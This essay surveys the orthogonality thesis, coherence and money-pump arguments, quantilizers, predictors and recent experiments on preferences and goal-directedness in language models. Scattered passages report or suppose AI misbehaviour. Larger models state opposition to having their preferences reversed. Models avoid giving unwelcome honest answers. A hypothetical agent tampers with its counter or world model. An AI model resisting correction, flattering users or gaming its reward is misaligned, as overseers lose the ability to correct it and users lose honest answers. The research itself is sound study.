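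They distinguish two versions of the thesis, using "strong" and "weak" differently from Arbital. Their strong thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any goal in every environment. Their weak thesis is that for more or less any such pair, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. They claim to have counterexamples only to the strong thesis.

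Bostrom's claim about what "could in principle" exist is much closer to the weak thesis. A highly intelligent machine that cared only about paperclips might soon change its goals or fail to survive among fierce competitors, but it could exist until then, and it could last elsewhere. Miller and colleagues' argument bears more directly on the idea that agents tend to preserve their final goals. In 2012, Bostrom described this as a general tendency with exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that potential partners will trust it. Miller and colleagues accept that their scenarios can be read as exceptions to that tendency, but they prefer to present them as exceptions to orthogonality because the change in goals usually depends on the machine's intelligence.

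### Agents that model themselves

Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, as when an agent wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis* argues that this exception covers every powerful agent that acts on the physical world. Such an agent needs a model of the world, and the model must include the agent because the agent is an important part of the world.

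The essay divides the agent into a world model, a value function that ranks states of the world, and a search function that uses both to choose actions that lead to high-value states. A separate process updates the model to reduce prediction error. If this process became too powerful, it could reduce the error by supplying false predictions that led the search function to make them come true. If the search function became too powerful, it could tamper with the model so that the world appeared to have high value. The essay concludes that the value function must include an instruction not to break the world model, to prevent this tampering, and that a powerful agent therefore cannot have just any goal.

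A commenter replied that the agent can want an accurate model purely as an instrumental goal, but conceded that it must start with some model, or it could not work out that a better one would help. The commenter also complained that the essay treats the model and the values as separate agents in conflict. The essay's author answered that an agent that is part of the world must still optimise for a correct model and a better world at once. That is true, but having to optimise for both doesn't make both final goals.

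Another commenter responded to the claim about tampering. Suppose a machine can either build a factory that will make 1,000 paperclips or alter its paperclip counter to show a billion. If its goal is a high reading on the counter, a sufficiently intelligent machine will alter the counter and achieve that goal. If its goal is real paperclips, it will judge both plans by its present, accurate model, which predicts that altering the counter will produce no paperclips, so it will build the factory. Neither case is an exception to the thesis, but the example shows how easily a designer could give a machine the wrong goal.

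The essay also concludes too quickly that an agent's goal refers to the agent because its model of the world does. A paperclip maximiser has to know that it exists and that its actions have effects, but it needs to care about itself only as a means of making paperclips.

The orthogonality thesis thus survives for bounded agents, but each goal takes up memory that the agent could otherwise use to be more intelligent. If a machine has m bits of memory and needs k of them to store its goal, it has m − k left for knowledge and skills. When k is tiny compared with m, replacing one goal with another hardly affects how intelligent the machine can be. When k is close to m, storing the goal leaves too little memory for the machine to be intelligent. If human values are very complex, as many writers have argued, a machine short of memory would have to give up a full account of them long before it had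 to give up the goal of making paperclips, which takes few bits to store.

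## Intelligence without a utility function

Every policy maximises some utility function over histories, so in that weak sense every machine has one. Many writers on AI hold the stronger view that a sufficiently capable agent will have preferences over outcomes that a single utility function represents, because otherwise it would sometimes make choices that are worse by its own standards. If these "coherence arguments" succeed, the orthogonality thesis is in practice a thesis about utility functions. Otherwise, some capable systems may have goals of another form, and some may have no goals at all.

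### A money pump with prices

Johan Gustafsson opens his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with an academic choosing among three contracts in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more.

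She holds contract A. She pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She prefers each new contract to the one she gives up, yet she ends up with A again and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

Foresight would save her from this scheme. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that she would accept the last one, so accepting the second would lead back to A. Refusing the second would leave her with C, which she prefers to A. She therefore stops after one trade, having paid $20 for something she wanted.

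Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean says that she can pay $20 now and keep A for good. If she refuses, he will offer her B, and if she refuses that, he will offer her C. If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A for free. She reasons backwards again. At the last offer she would take C over A, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between A for $20 and B. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays for a contract that she could have kept for free, although she knew the whole scheme.

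This is a good argument against cyclic preferences, but a utility function requires more than an absence of cycles. Gustafsson finds money pumps for three of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but only "almost a money-pump argument" for the fourth, continuity. His pumps for transitivity and independence assume completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. The case for a utility function therefore depends largely on whether an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation.

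### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can be intelligent without a utility function. He checked the theorems that writers on AI cite for the claim that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies, and found that none supports it. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences a utility function can represent, but it is not about losses. "Dutch book" arguments are about guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

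An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it has to do something when it faces two options. Thornley gives the example of someone who must choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make them prefer that pot. But they may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap.

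An observer who records only choices will not notice such gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the data used to align AI systems generally come from people who must state a preference between two alternatives and may not call them incomparable. As a result, a fully rational person can appear to have limited rationality.

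The usual way to represent incomplete preferences is with a set of utility functions, where the agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. One function might score the egg 7, the egg less a dollar 6, and the album 2. Another might score them 3, 2 and 8. Both functions rank the egg above the egg less a dollar, but the album ranks last on the first function and first on the second, so the agent has a gap between the album and each of the other two options.

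This representation has an awkward consequence for gambles. If one prize scores 10 and 0 on the two functions, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both, then a coin toss between the first two averages 5 on both functions. The agent therefore prefers the coin toss to the third prize, although it prefers neither of the prizes it might win to the third. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that such conflicts are unavoidable if the agent satisfies the independence axiom and has gaps in its preferences over a rich enough range of options. An agent with incomplete preferences may therefore have to give up another plausible principle, which is different from losing money.

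In the simplest attempt to exploit such an agent, the agent holds the egg, and someone offers to swap it for the album, then the album for the egg less a dollar. The agent's preferences permit both trades, but if it makes both, it has lost a dollar for nothing. To prevent this, Thornley recommends that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, the agent will then refuse the egg less a dollar and keep the album, which its preferences also permit.

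Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent act against a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The rule forbids X because X is worse than A. This could conflict with the agent's preferences only if it preferred X to Y. But then X and Y would both be worse than A, and an agent that saw this coming would not have turned A down. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that Petersen later developed this reply into a formal rule of choice, and concludes that rational agents need not be representable as maximising expected utility.

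Gustafsson had already built a stronger pump against incomplete preferences. The agent could have the egg for nothing, but it faces up to four choices in a row:

1. Take the egg less $1, or continue.
2. Take the egg less $2, or continue.
3. Take the album, or continue.
4. Take the whole egg, or the album less $1.

Gustafsson argues that a rational agent should take what is on offer if continuing might leave it with something worse and could not leave it with anything it prefers. At the fourth choice the agent might take the album less $1, so at the third it should take the album. The second choice is then between the egg less $2 and the album, and the agent might take either. At the first choice it should take the egg less $1, because continuing might leave it with the egg less $2.

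An agent that follows Thornley's rule also avoids this pump. It can continue three times because it knows that it will not accept the album less $1 after turning down the album. It then takes the whole egg.

Gustafsson would reply that the rule is irrational. He holds that only the options an agent can still reach should affect whether a choice is rational, so options it turned down earlier are irrelevant. He calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* (2024) identifies the principle as the critical assumption that all his agents share.

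The principle has some appeal as a claim about human rationality, since it seems odd that two people who hold the same album and have the same preferences should treat the same offer differently because one of them once owned an egg. But Thornley points out that a prediction about advanced AI requires the claim that such systems will in fact satisfy the axioms. An engineer could give a machine a record of the options it has turned down and a rule that consults the record, and the machine would keep its money whether or not its reasons were rational.

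A utility function over whole histories still fits this machine's behaviour, as it fits a rock's. But no single function reproduces the machine's preferences between outcomes, because any such function would rank every pair of outcomes, including those the machine leaves unranked.

### From coherence to goals

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah accepts for the sake of argument that an advanced system will look like an expected-utility maximiser, but denies that it must therefore have goals. His examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. There is no particular way to exploit either of them, and it is hard to say what they would lose if somebody did.

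These systems may seem too stupid to matter, so Shah describes a more intelligent one. It knows how the world will develop and how to intervene to bring about various outcomes, but this knowledge has no effect on its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that only tells us what people choose to build, not whether intelligence by itself implies goals. He also expects a machine with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, since a function must be relatively simple to be represented explicitly.

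In the comments on Thornley's essay, Shah offered a small theorem. If an agent puts a price on every move from one possible world to another, and no circular series of moves can make it pay, then its preferences are not circular. Shah noted that putting a price on every move assumes completeness. Thornley answered that the theorem rules out circular preferences but does not produce a utility function. By the end they agreed about what the theorems establish and disagreed only about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

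Another objection is that, even if money pumps work, protecting an advanced system from them may not be worthwhile. A company whose three directors vote on every decision can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each director is consistent, and companies like this survive in competitive markets. To exploit a cycle, somebody has to know about it and control the goods involved. A swindler who cannot find a cycle can lie instead, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against lies. Checking a vast set of preferences for consistency also takes computation that a machine could use to understand the stock market. So we might expect capable systems to be free of their most harmful inconsistencies, without expecting them to be fully consistent.

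The best way to defend coherence arguments is to accept much of this and claim less. Grace replies to Shah that coherence concerns the beliefs and preferences a system actually has, not ones an observer could invent to fit its behaviour. If a delivery robot really cares about saving fuel but wastes it by driving in circles, becoming more coherent will change what it does. The research group AI Impacts claims only that there is some pressure towards coherence.

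Training can supply that pressure. When developers reward a system for the results it achieves, policies that go round in circles receive less reward, so training tends to eliminate them. A utility function could rank circular histories above everything else, but a system with that preference would do badly in almost any such training environment.

I think this is a strong reason to expect a certain kind of AI system to behave coherently, but the coherence comes mostly from the training. Training grades outcomes, so the system comes to act as though they matter. We can then use a coherence argument to predict how a competent system that cares about outcomes will choose between them, but not to show that a system cares about outcomes in the first place. Similarly, Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that advanced AI will be goal-directed, but that coherence theorems are not among them.

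### Rules and quantilizers

A capable system might follow rules about its own actions instead of pursuing outcomes. For example, a program that books flights and has a rule against lying might pay $200 more for a ticket because the cheaper fare requires lying about the passenger's age, yet refuse to pay $200 to stop another program from telling the same lie. A utility function that scores only money and the total number of lies cannot fit both choices. The program's goal is to book cheap flights, and the rule limits how it can do that without giving it a goal of reducing the number of lies in the world.

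If we take away the flights and leave only rules, we get something like Shah's agent that chooses actions whose names begin with A. Its rule might be long and subtle, but the agent never chooses an action for its effects.

A quantilizer has a utility function but does not maximise it. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2016 as a way to limit the damage from a badly chosen function. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the plans a careful human might produce. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, with the same relative probabilities as in the base distribution.

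Imagine that one human plan in a million would be disastrous, but that a flaw in the utility function gives this plan the highest score. A maximiser would choose it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it with probability

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000 runs. In general, for any harm that we can measure, the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the base distribution. The guarantee weakens with repeated use. Over 10,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. Reducing q makes the system more effective by its own utility function and less safe, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the plans that the base distribution contains.

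### Preferences written as beliefs

Active inference is a theory of living things that seems not to need utility functions. An organism must stay within a narrow range of states to survive, and according to the theory it does so by minimising surprise. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) describes two ways to do this. The organism can change its model to fit the world, or act so that the world fits its model. A person who expects to be warm and finds the room cold can revise the expectation or turn on the heating.

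The theory thus writes preferences as prior beliefs about what the organism will observe. Let P(o) be the prior probability of observation o, and let Q(o | π) be the probability of o if the system follows policy π. The surprise of an observation is −ln P(o), so a system that minimises expected surprise chooses the policy with the lowest value of

−Σ Q(o | π) · ln P(o).

If we define U(o) = ln P(o), this is the same as choosing the policy with the highest expected U. Conversely, for any utility function over finitely many observations, we can set P(o) proportional to e^U(o), and minimising surprise will then maximise expected utility. In this form, active inference is equivalent to expected-utility theory.

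Other forms differ. Some systems minimise the mismatch between the distribution they predict and their prior, which is

Σ Q(o | π) · ln [Q(o | π) / P(o)].

A system whose prior gives warmth a probability of 0.8 and cold a probability of 0.2 would then evaluate three rooms as follows, with lower numbers being better:

| Room | Expected surprise | Mismatch with prior |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable heater, always warm | 0.22 | 0.22 |
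| Faulty heater, warm 80 per cent of the time | 0.50 | 0 |
| No heater, always cold | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The system chooses the reliable heater if it minimises expected surprise, but the faulty one if it minimises mismatch, because the faulty heater's odds of warmth and cold match its prior exactly. In the second case, it prefers a gamble between warmth and cold to either for certain. No utility function over warmth and cold allows this preference, because the expected utility of a gamble always lies between the utilities of its outcomes. Standard versions of active inference also reward the system for learning about the hidden causes of what it observes. An expected-utility maximiser values that knowledge only if it is useful or its utility function rewards it.

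Kapelko observes that a policy that minimises a loss behaves as if it were maximising some reward, but so does any policy, so this does not make the two theories equivalent. By Smith's test of direction of fit, the prior in this example is a desire, even if the theory describes it as a belief, because it persists when the room is cold and causes the system to turn on the heating.

### Does a predictor want to predict?

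A pure predictor takes in some information and assigns probabilities to what it has not seen. The original language models were pure predictors. During training, a program scored them on the probability they gave to the word that actually came next, and adjusted them to raise that probability. This training does not establish that accurate prediction was their goal.

An example suggests why this does not follow. A government asks a predictor how likely a bank is to fail this week, and publishes the answer. If the predictor answers 99 per cent, customers panic and the bank fails with a probability of 99 per cent. If it answers 10 per cent, they stay calm and the bank fails with a probability of 10 per cent. Both answers would be accurate, but they do not leave the same amount of uncertainty. Measured by the usual penalty, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, the expected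 error is

- 0.06 for the answer of 99 per cent, and
- 0.33 for the answer of 10 per cent.

A system whose final goal is to predict accurately should answer 99 per cent and ruin the bank, because a ruined bank is easier to predict. It should also take any other chance to make the world simpler.

Like the other supervised learners Butlin discusses, a predictor trained on old banking records could not learn to choose answers for their effects. Training made it accurate but gave it no tendency to seek accuracy by other means.

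This could change if the developers kept retraining the predictor on events that its own published answers had influenced. Versions whose answers happened to make events more predictable would then score better, and training would favour them. So whether prediction becomes a goal depends partly on whether the predictor's outputs can affect its later scores.

A predictor may also represent many goals without pursuing them. Working out what a chess player is aiming at helps it predict the next move, and working out what a paperclip maximiser would do helps it continue such a machine's diary. Similarly, a biographer can understand a tyrant's ambitions in detail and share none of them. However, a system that had some other goal, and predicted well only as a means to it, could give the same answers on the training data. Knowing that developers trained a system only to predict is therefore a reason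 to doubt that it has goals, but not proof that it has none.

### Scientist AI and long tasks

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose deliberately building powerful AI as a predictor. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. A world model would generate theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Both parts would account for uncertainty, so that when several theories fit the data, the answer would reflect all of them instead of relying confidently on one.

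The design tries to avoid two sources of goals in current systems. A language model that imitates human writing may pick up human aims, and one trained on human approval of its answers may learn to please people. A Scientist AI would treat what people say as something to explain and would not assume it is true. A mayor's denial of taking bribes, for example, would be evidence about the mayor. Bengio and colleagues also argue that each question has a correct probability given the data and the prior, so a well-trained system could not choose answers to serve a purpose of its own.

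Bengio and his colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI to help human scientists and as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was low enough. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

Nate Soares's argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023) is an objection to the proposal. Long tasks run into obstacles that the initial plan did not cover, so a system can complete them only if it notices each obstacle and finds another way to the same result. Repeatedly finding a way to the same result is what a behaviourist means by wanting it. Soares concludes that we should not expect to get the ability without the wanting, because they are nearly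 the same thing. He makes no claim about feelings or about what the system is like inside.

This seems right about whatever carries out the whole task, but that need not be the predictor. To find a cure for a disease, for example, researchers might ask a Scientist AI which of ten compounds is most likely to work, test that compound and, if it fails, report the failure and ask again. The researchers, using their tool, are steering persistently towards a cure. If they let a program run the experiments and submit the next question automatically, the program and the predictor together do the steering.

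Turning a good predictor into an agent takes little work. The predictor already supplies the probabilities that a planner needs, so someone only has to add a way of scoring outcomes and a loop that carries out the best action. Armstrong's combination of an oracle and a simple chooser works in the same way. One can even leave out the scores by asking the predictor what a skilled engineer would type next, running that command, and feeding the result back to it.

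Soares's argument therefore leaves open the possibility that a Scientist AI could be very intelligent without being an agent, but it suggests that such a system will not do the long tasks people most want from AI agents unless people steer it or attach something that does. Bengio and colleagues could accept this, since they want people to do the steering, but their design cannot stop others from automating it.

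### Which of these systems are agents

"No utility function", "no goal" and "no motivation" are separate claims. The table excludes the trivial utility function that fits any behaviour. In the table, a system has a goal if assuming that it aims at some outcome helps to predict what it does.

| System | Utility function over outcomes? | Goal? | Internal motivational state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with incomplete preferences | no single one | yes | yes, if it stores its rankings and acts on them |
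| System with only action rules | no | no | no |
| Quantilizer | yes, but does not maximise it | yes | yes |
| Active-inference system | in some versions | yes | yes, its fixed prior |
| Pure predictor | no | no | no |
| Predictor in a loop that acts | depends on the loop | yes | only if something in the loop ranks outcomes |

Agents with incomplete preferences, quantilizers and active-inference systems count as agents under both behavioural and functional definitions, though a biological definition would also require them to maintain themselves. The orthogonality thesis covers all three, because an engineer could build a goal such as paperclips or happy people into an agent's incomplete preference ranking, a quantilizer's scores or an active-inference system's prior. To cover incomplete preferences, the term "final goal" has to include partial rankings. For example, a machine might pursue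 both paperclips and grains of sand without a fixed rate for trading one for the other. A quantilizer can predict and plan very well for any goal, but how well it achieves the goal depends on the plans in its base distribution.

A system that has only action rules and a system that only predicts are agents only in the textbook sense that they take inputs and produce outputs. Neither has final goals, so the orthogonality thesis, which is about which goals agents can have, does not apply to them. They are not counterexamples to it, because it does not imply that everything intelligent has a goal.

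If anything, pure predictors support Bostrom's case. Someone who thinks that great intelligence brings a particular goal has to explain why a system could predict the world better than any human and still lack that goal. Once the predictor is part of a loop, the goal comes from what was added to the predictor. A loop built around the same predictor will pursue paperclips or cures, depending on whether it scores outcomes by the number of paperclips or the number of patients cured.

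## What is known about goals and preferences in trained AI systems

Developers do not write a goal into a language model, as they could write "number of paperclips" into a planner, and nobody can simply read one off its billions of parameters. Researchers have looked for goals and preferences by offering models choices, watching them work, examining their internal activity and retraining them to see what changes. The results conflict, and a model can appear to have firm preferences on one test and none on another.

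### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each question presented two outcomes as options A and B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only a one-letter answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

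There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about a sample, concentrating on pairs whose ranking was still unclear. They then gave each outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the following formula matched the model's answers as closely as possible:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. Equal means give 50 per cent.

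Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak 84 per cent of the time, and the kayak over a cloud storage account 84 per cent of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the mean utilities in each pair must be one unit apart, because Φ(1) is about 0.84. The horse is then two units above the storage account, so the formula predicts that the model will pick the horse over the account 98 per cent of the time. If the model picks the horse only half the time, the utility function fits badly. This test can fail, unlike the construction that finds a utility function over histories for any behaviour.

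The fitted utility functions predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. The chance of finding a preference cycle among three outcomes fell below 1 per cent in the largest. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. Larger models tended to value intermediate situations by where they would probably lead, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by making hard work reduce the chance of promotion. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

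Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their strong preferences had been reversed, though they expressed this only in answers to questions, not by resisting retraining.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Their results do show that a single ranking summarises most of the preferences these models state. This is a behavioural goal only in a weak sense, because the model just answers with a single letter and nothing happens as a result. Learning how people talk is also enough to explain some of the fit, since any system that has done so will rank a kayak above an asteroid impact.

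### Order, wording and competing rankings

Models often favour one answer position. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tends to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B", whichever outcome has that label. Mazeika and colleagues average the answers over both orders of the outcomes, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. They argue that models express indifference this way when forced to choose, because averaging made the utility functions fit much better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the model had a habit of answering "A" whenever it had no strong reason for either answer. A forced choice also cannot distinguish indifference from the preferential gaps that Thornley describes.

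Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the study's main findings do not replicate when models can answer that they are indifferent. They also gave five models 180 survey questions about social attitudes. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

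To check their results, Mazeika and colleagues had translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors and placed them among software logs. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. Both sets of results may be right, because a ranking that runs from an asteroid impact to receiving $500,000 will look much the same after a few neighbouring outcomes swap places, while a survey answer can easily change from "agree" to "strongly agree".

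The inconsistencies also have a pattern, which is a more serious problem for the single utility function. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven models on four sets of 50 items, using every possible pair within each set. In one set, the model had to decide which of two people a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B chose to kill a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured killing the old woman over the athlete. Significant inconsistency remained even when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

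A model may draw on several rankings, each of them consistent. If it uses the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Explaining the choices on the car dilemmas took the equivalent of about five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B and only one for Gemma 4 31B, though explaining Gemma's preferences among jokes took about three.

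Their test assumes that random noise affects every item alike. In *Utility Engineering*, the variances differ between outcomes. This could explain milder irregularities without a second ranking, but no choice of means and variances can produce a cycle like the one in the car example. Accounting for OLMo 3 7B's answers about which American cities have more people took nearly five rankings, which is a better reason for caution. Population is a question of fact, so multiple rankings may sometimes reflect muddled knowledge instead of competing values. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

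Models' judgements about other people's preferences are inconsistent too. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a rug, she should be willing to give up the rug and $10 for the lamp. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise models' answers to such questions about a person described to them. This suggests that some of the models' inconsistency may come from how they make comparisons in general, though it is not evidence about their own goals.

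### From choosing to doing

A preference matters more if it affects what a system does. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job, models were more likely to choose the shorter one if the job was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions if the honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking.

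More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. But models with a strong position bias, a habit of choosing the first or second option, tend to produce cycles, and weaker models may have this bias more often. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position biases, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For tasks drawn from real occupations it was only −0.25, which is indistinguishable from chance with 13 models. They prefer the unfiltered results because a preference that depends on position is incoherent anyway. That is reasonable for judging whether a model can be exploited, but some of the trend may come from weaker position bias in better models rather than more coherent values.

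Wang and colleagues think many of these preferences were not deliberately trained, since developers want models to do tedious work, but they could not check this against versions of the models from before the later stages of training. In one of their most striking findings, models almost always preferred what the study calls leisure questions. The researchers had written these questions to elicit the kind of text models write when free to write anything, so a simpler explanation may be that models choose the text they produce most readily.

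Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it preferred. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write competition entries, which were essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's preference ranking. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

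| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better essays when urged to, but offering them what they preferred made no detectable difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve their essays compared with offering nothing. Letting the models reason before writing did not help either.

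A model might not believe in the sponsor, or might write for the user regardless of the prize. But its work got worse when the prize was harmful, so the promised outcome can affect the writing. Whatever produces these rankings does not seem to act as an internal motivation here. This is good evidence against treating a fitted utility function as a general motive, but it does not rule out motives that operate in narrower settings. Zhou and Ackerman mention work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their donation advice and which requests they refused.

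### Effort towards an assigned goal

Most people who use AI agents give them a goal, so one can also ask how fully an agent pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. If R is the average score an agent actually achieves, R₀ the average from acting at random, and R* the average it could achieve by using its abilities fully, then

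goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks, and can measure each block only roughly. Random towers average 15 centimetres. The model could reach 17 if it measured as carefully as it can, but it reaches 16.5. Its goal-directedness is its gain over random divided by the gain it could have made, or 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A less capable model that could reach only 16 centimetres, and did reach 16, would score 1.

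To estimate R*, the researchers tested each ability separately. Every model they compared measured a block more times when the task was only to find its height than when measuring was the first step in building a tower. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. When ranked by goal-directedness, the models came in a similar order across tasks, and that order did not closely follow their abilities.

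Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate ability from effort. Everitt and colleagues can separate them only because they assume that a model does its best on short, simple tasks. They also assess effort only towards the goal in the prompt. A model trained to be brief might stop measuring because brevity competes with the goal of height, so a low score could reflect another goal as easily as weak pursuit of the prompted one.

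*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent keeps pursuing its goal when the task changes. The agent coped with changes that left the difficulty the same and with tasks that required it to reach an intermediate goal first, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected it. These results support saying that the agent has its assigned goal in the behavioural sense, but they do not show that it would pursue a goal that nobody had assigned.

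### Steady pursuit of a wrong goal, or a mess

When a model does something nobody wanted, it may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be pursuing nothing consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which is more common by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error due to variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias, because its answers average 10, and a variance of 9, so its error-incoherence is 1. Both models have the same average squared error.

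The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples of each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was true even between attempts at the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones. As the Qwen3 models got larger, this share, called error-incoherence, fell on easy general-knowledge questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that rise was noisy.

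In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

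Their measure, however, is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a system becomes steadier. If a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, its error-incoherence is 20 per cent. A larger model with 1 of each has an error-incoherence of 50 per cent, although its variance is half as great. A system with a fixed goal can also produce scattered results, just as an archer aiming at the bull's-eye can land arrows all around it. The researchers also believe the training behind their tasks rewarded roughly the right thing. They say that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias might come to dominate as models improve.

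The experiments are therefore better evidence about how likely present methods are to produce a consistent paperclip maximiser than about whether one could exist. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance, as theory predicts, so some of the incoherence can be corrected. An agent acting in the world often cannot undo an action and try again, but better error correction might still make it more consistent.

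### What a model represents

Mazeika and colleagues also examined models' internal activations, which none of these tests involved. They used linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's activations trained to predict some quantity. A model read a description of one outcome, and the probe used its activations to predict the utility the researchers had assigned to that outcome. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utility function did.

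This shows that the model contains information about how it ranks outcomes, in a fairly simple form, but not that it uses that information to choose. The model might only be tracking how most people feel about asteroids and kayaks, like a predictor that represents goals without pursuing them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also looks for an agent's assigned task, and probes that recover it would have the same limitation. An agent has to keep track of its instructions to follow them, whether or not it has a motive in any richer sense.

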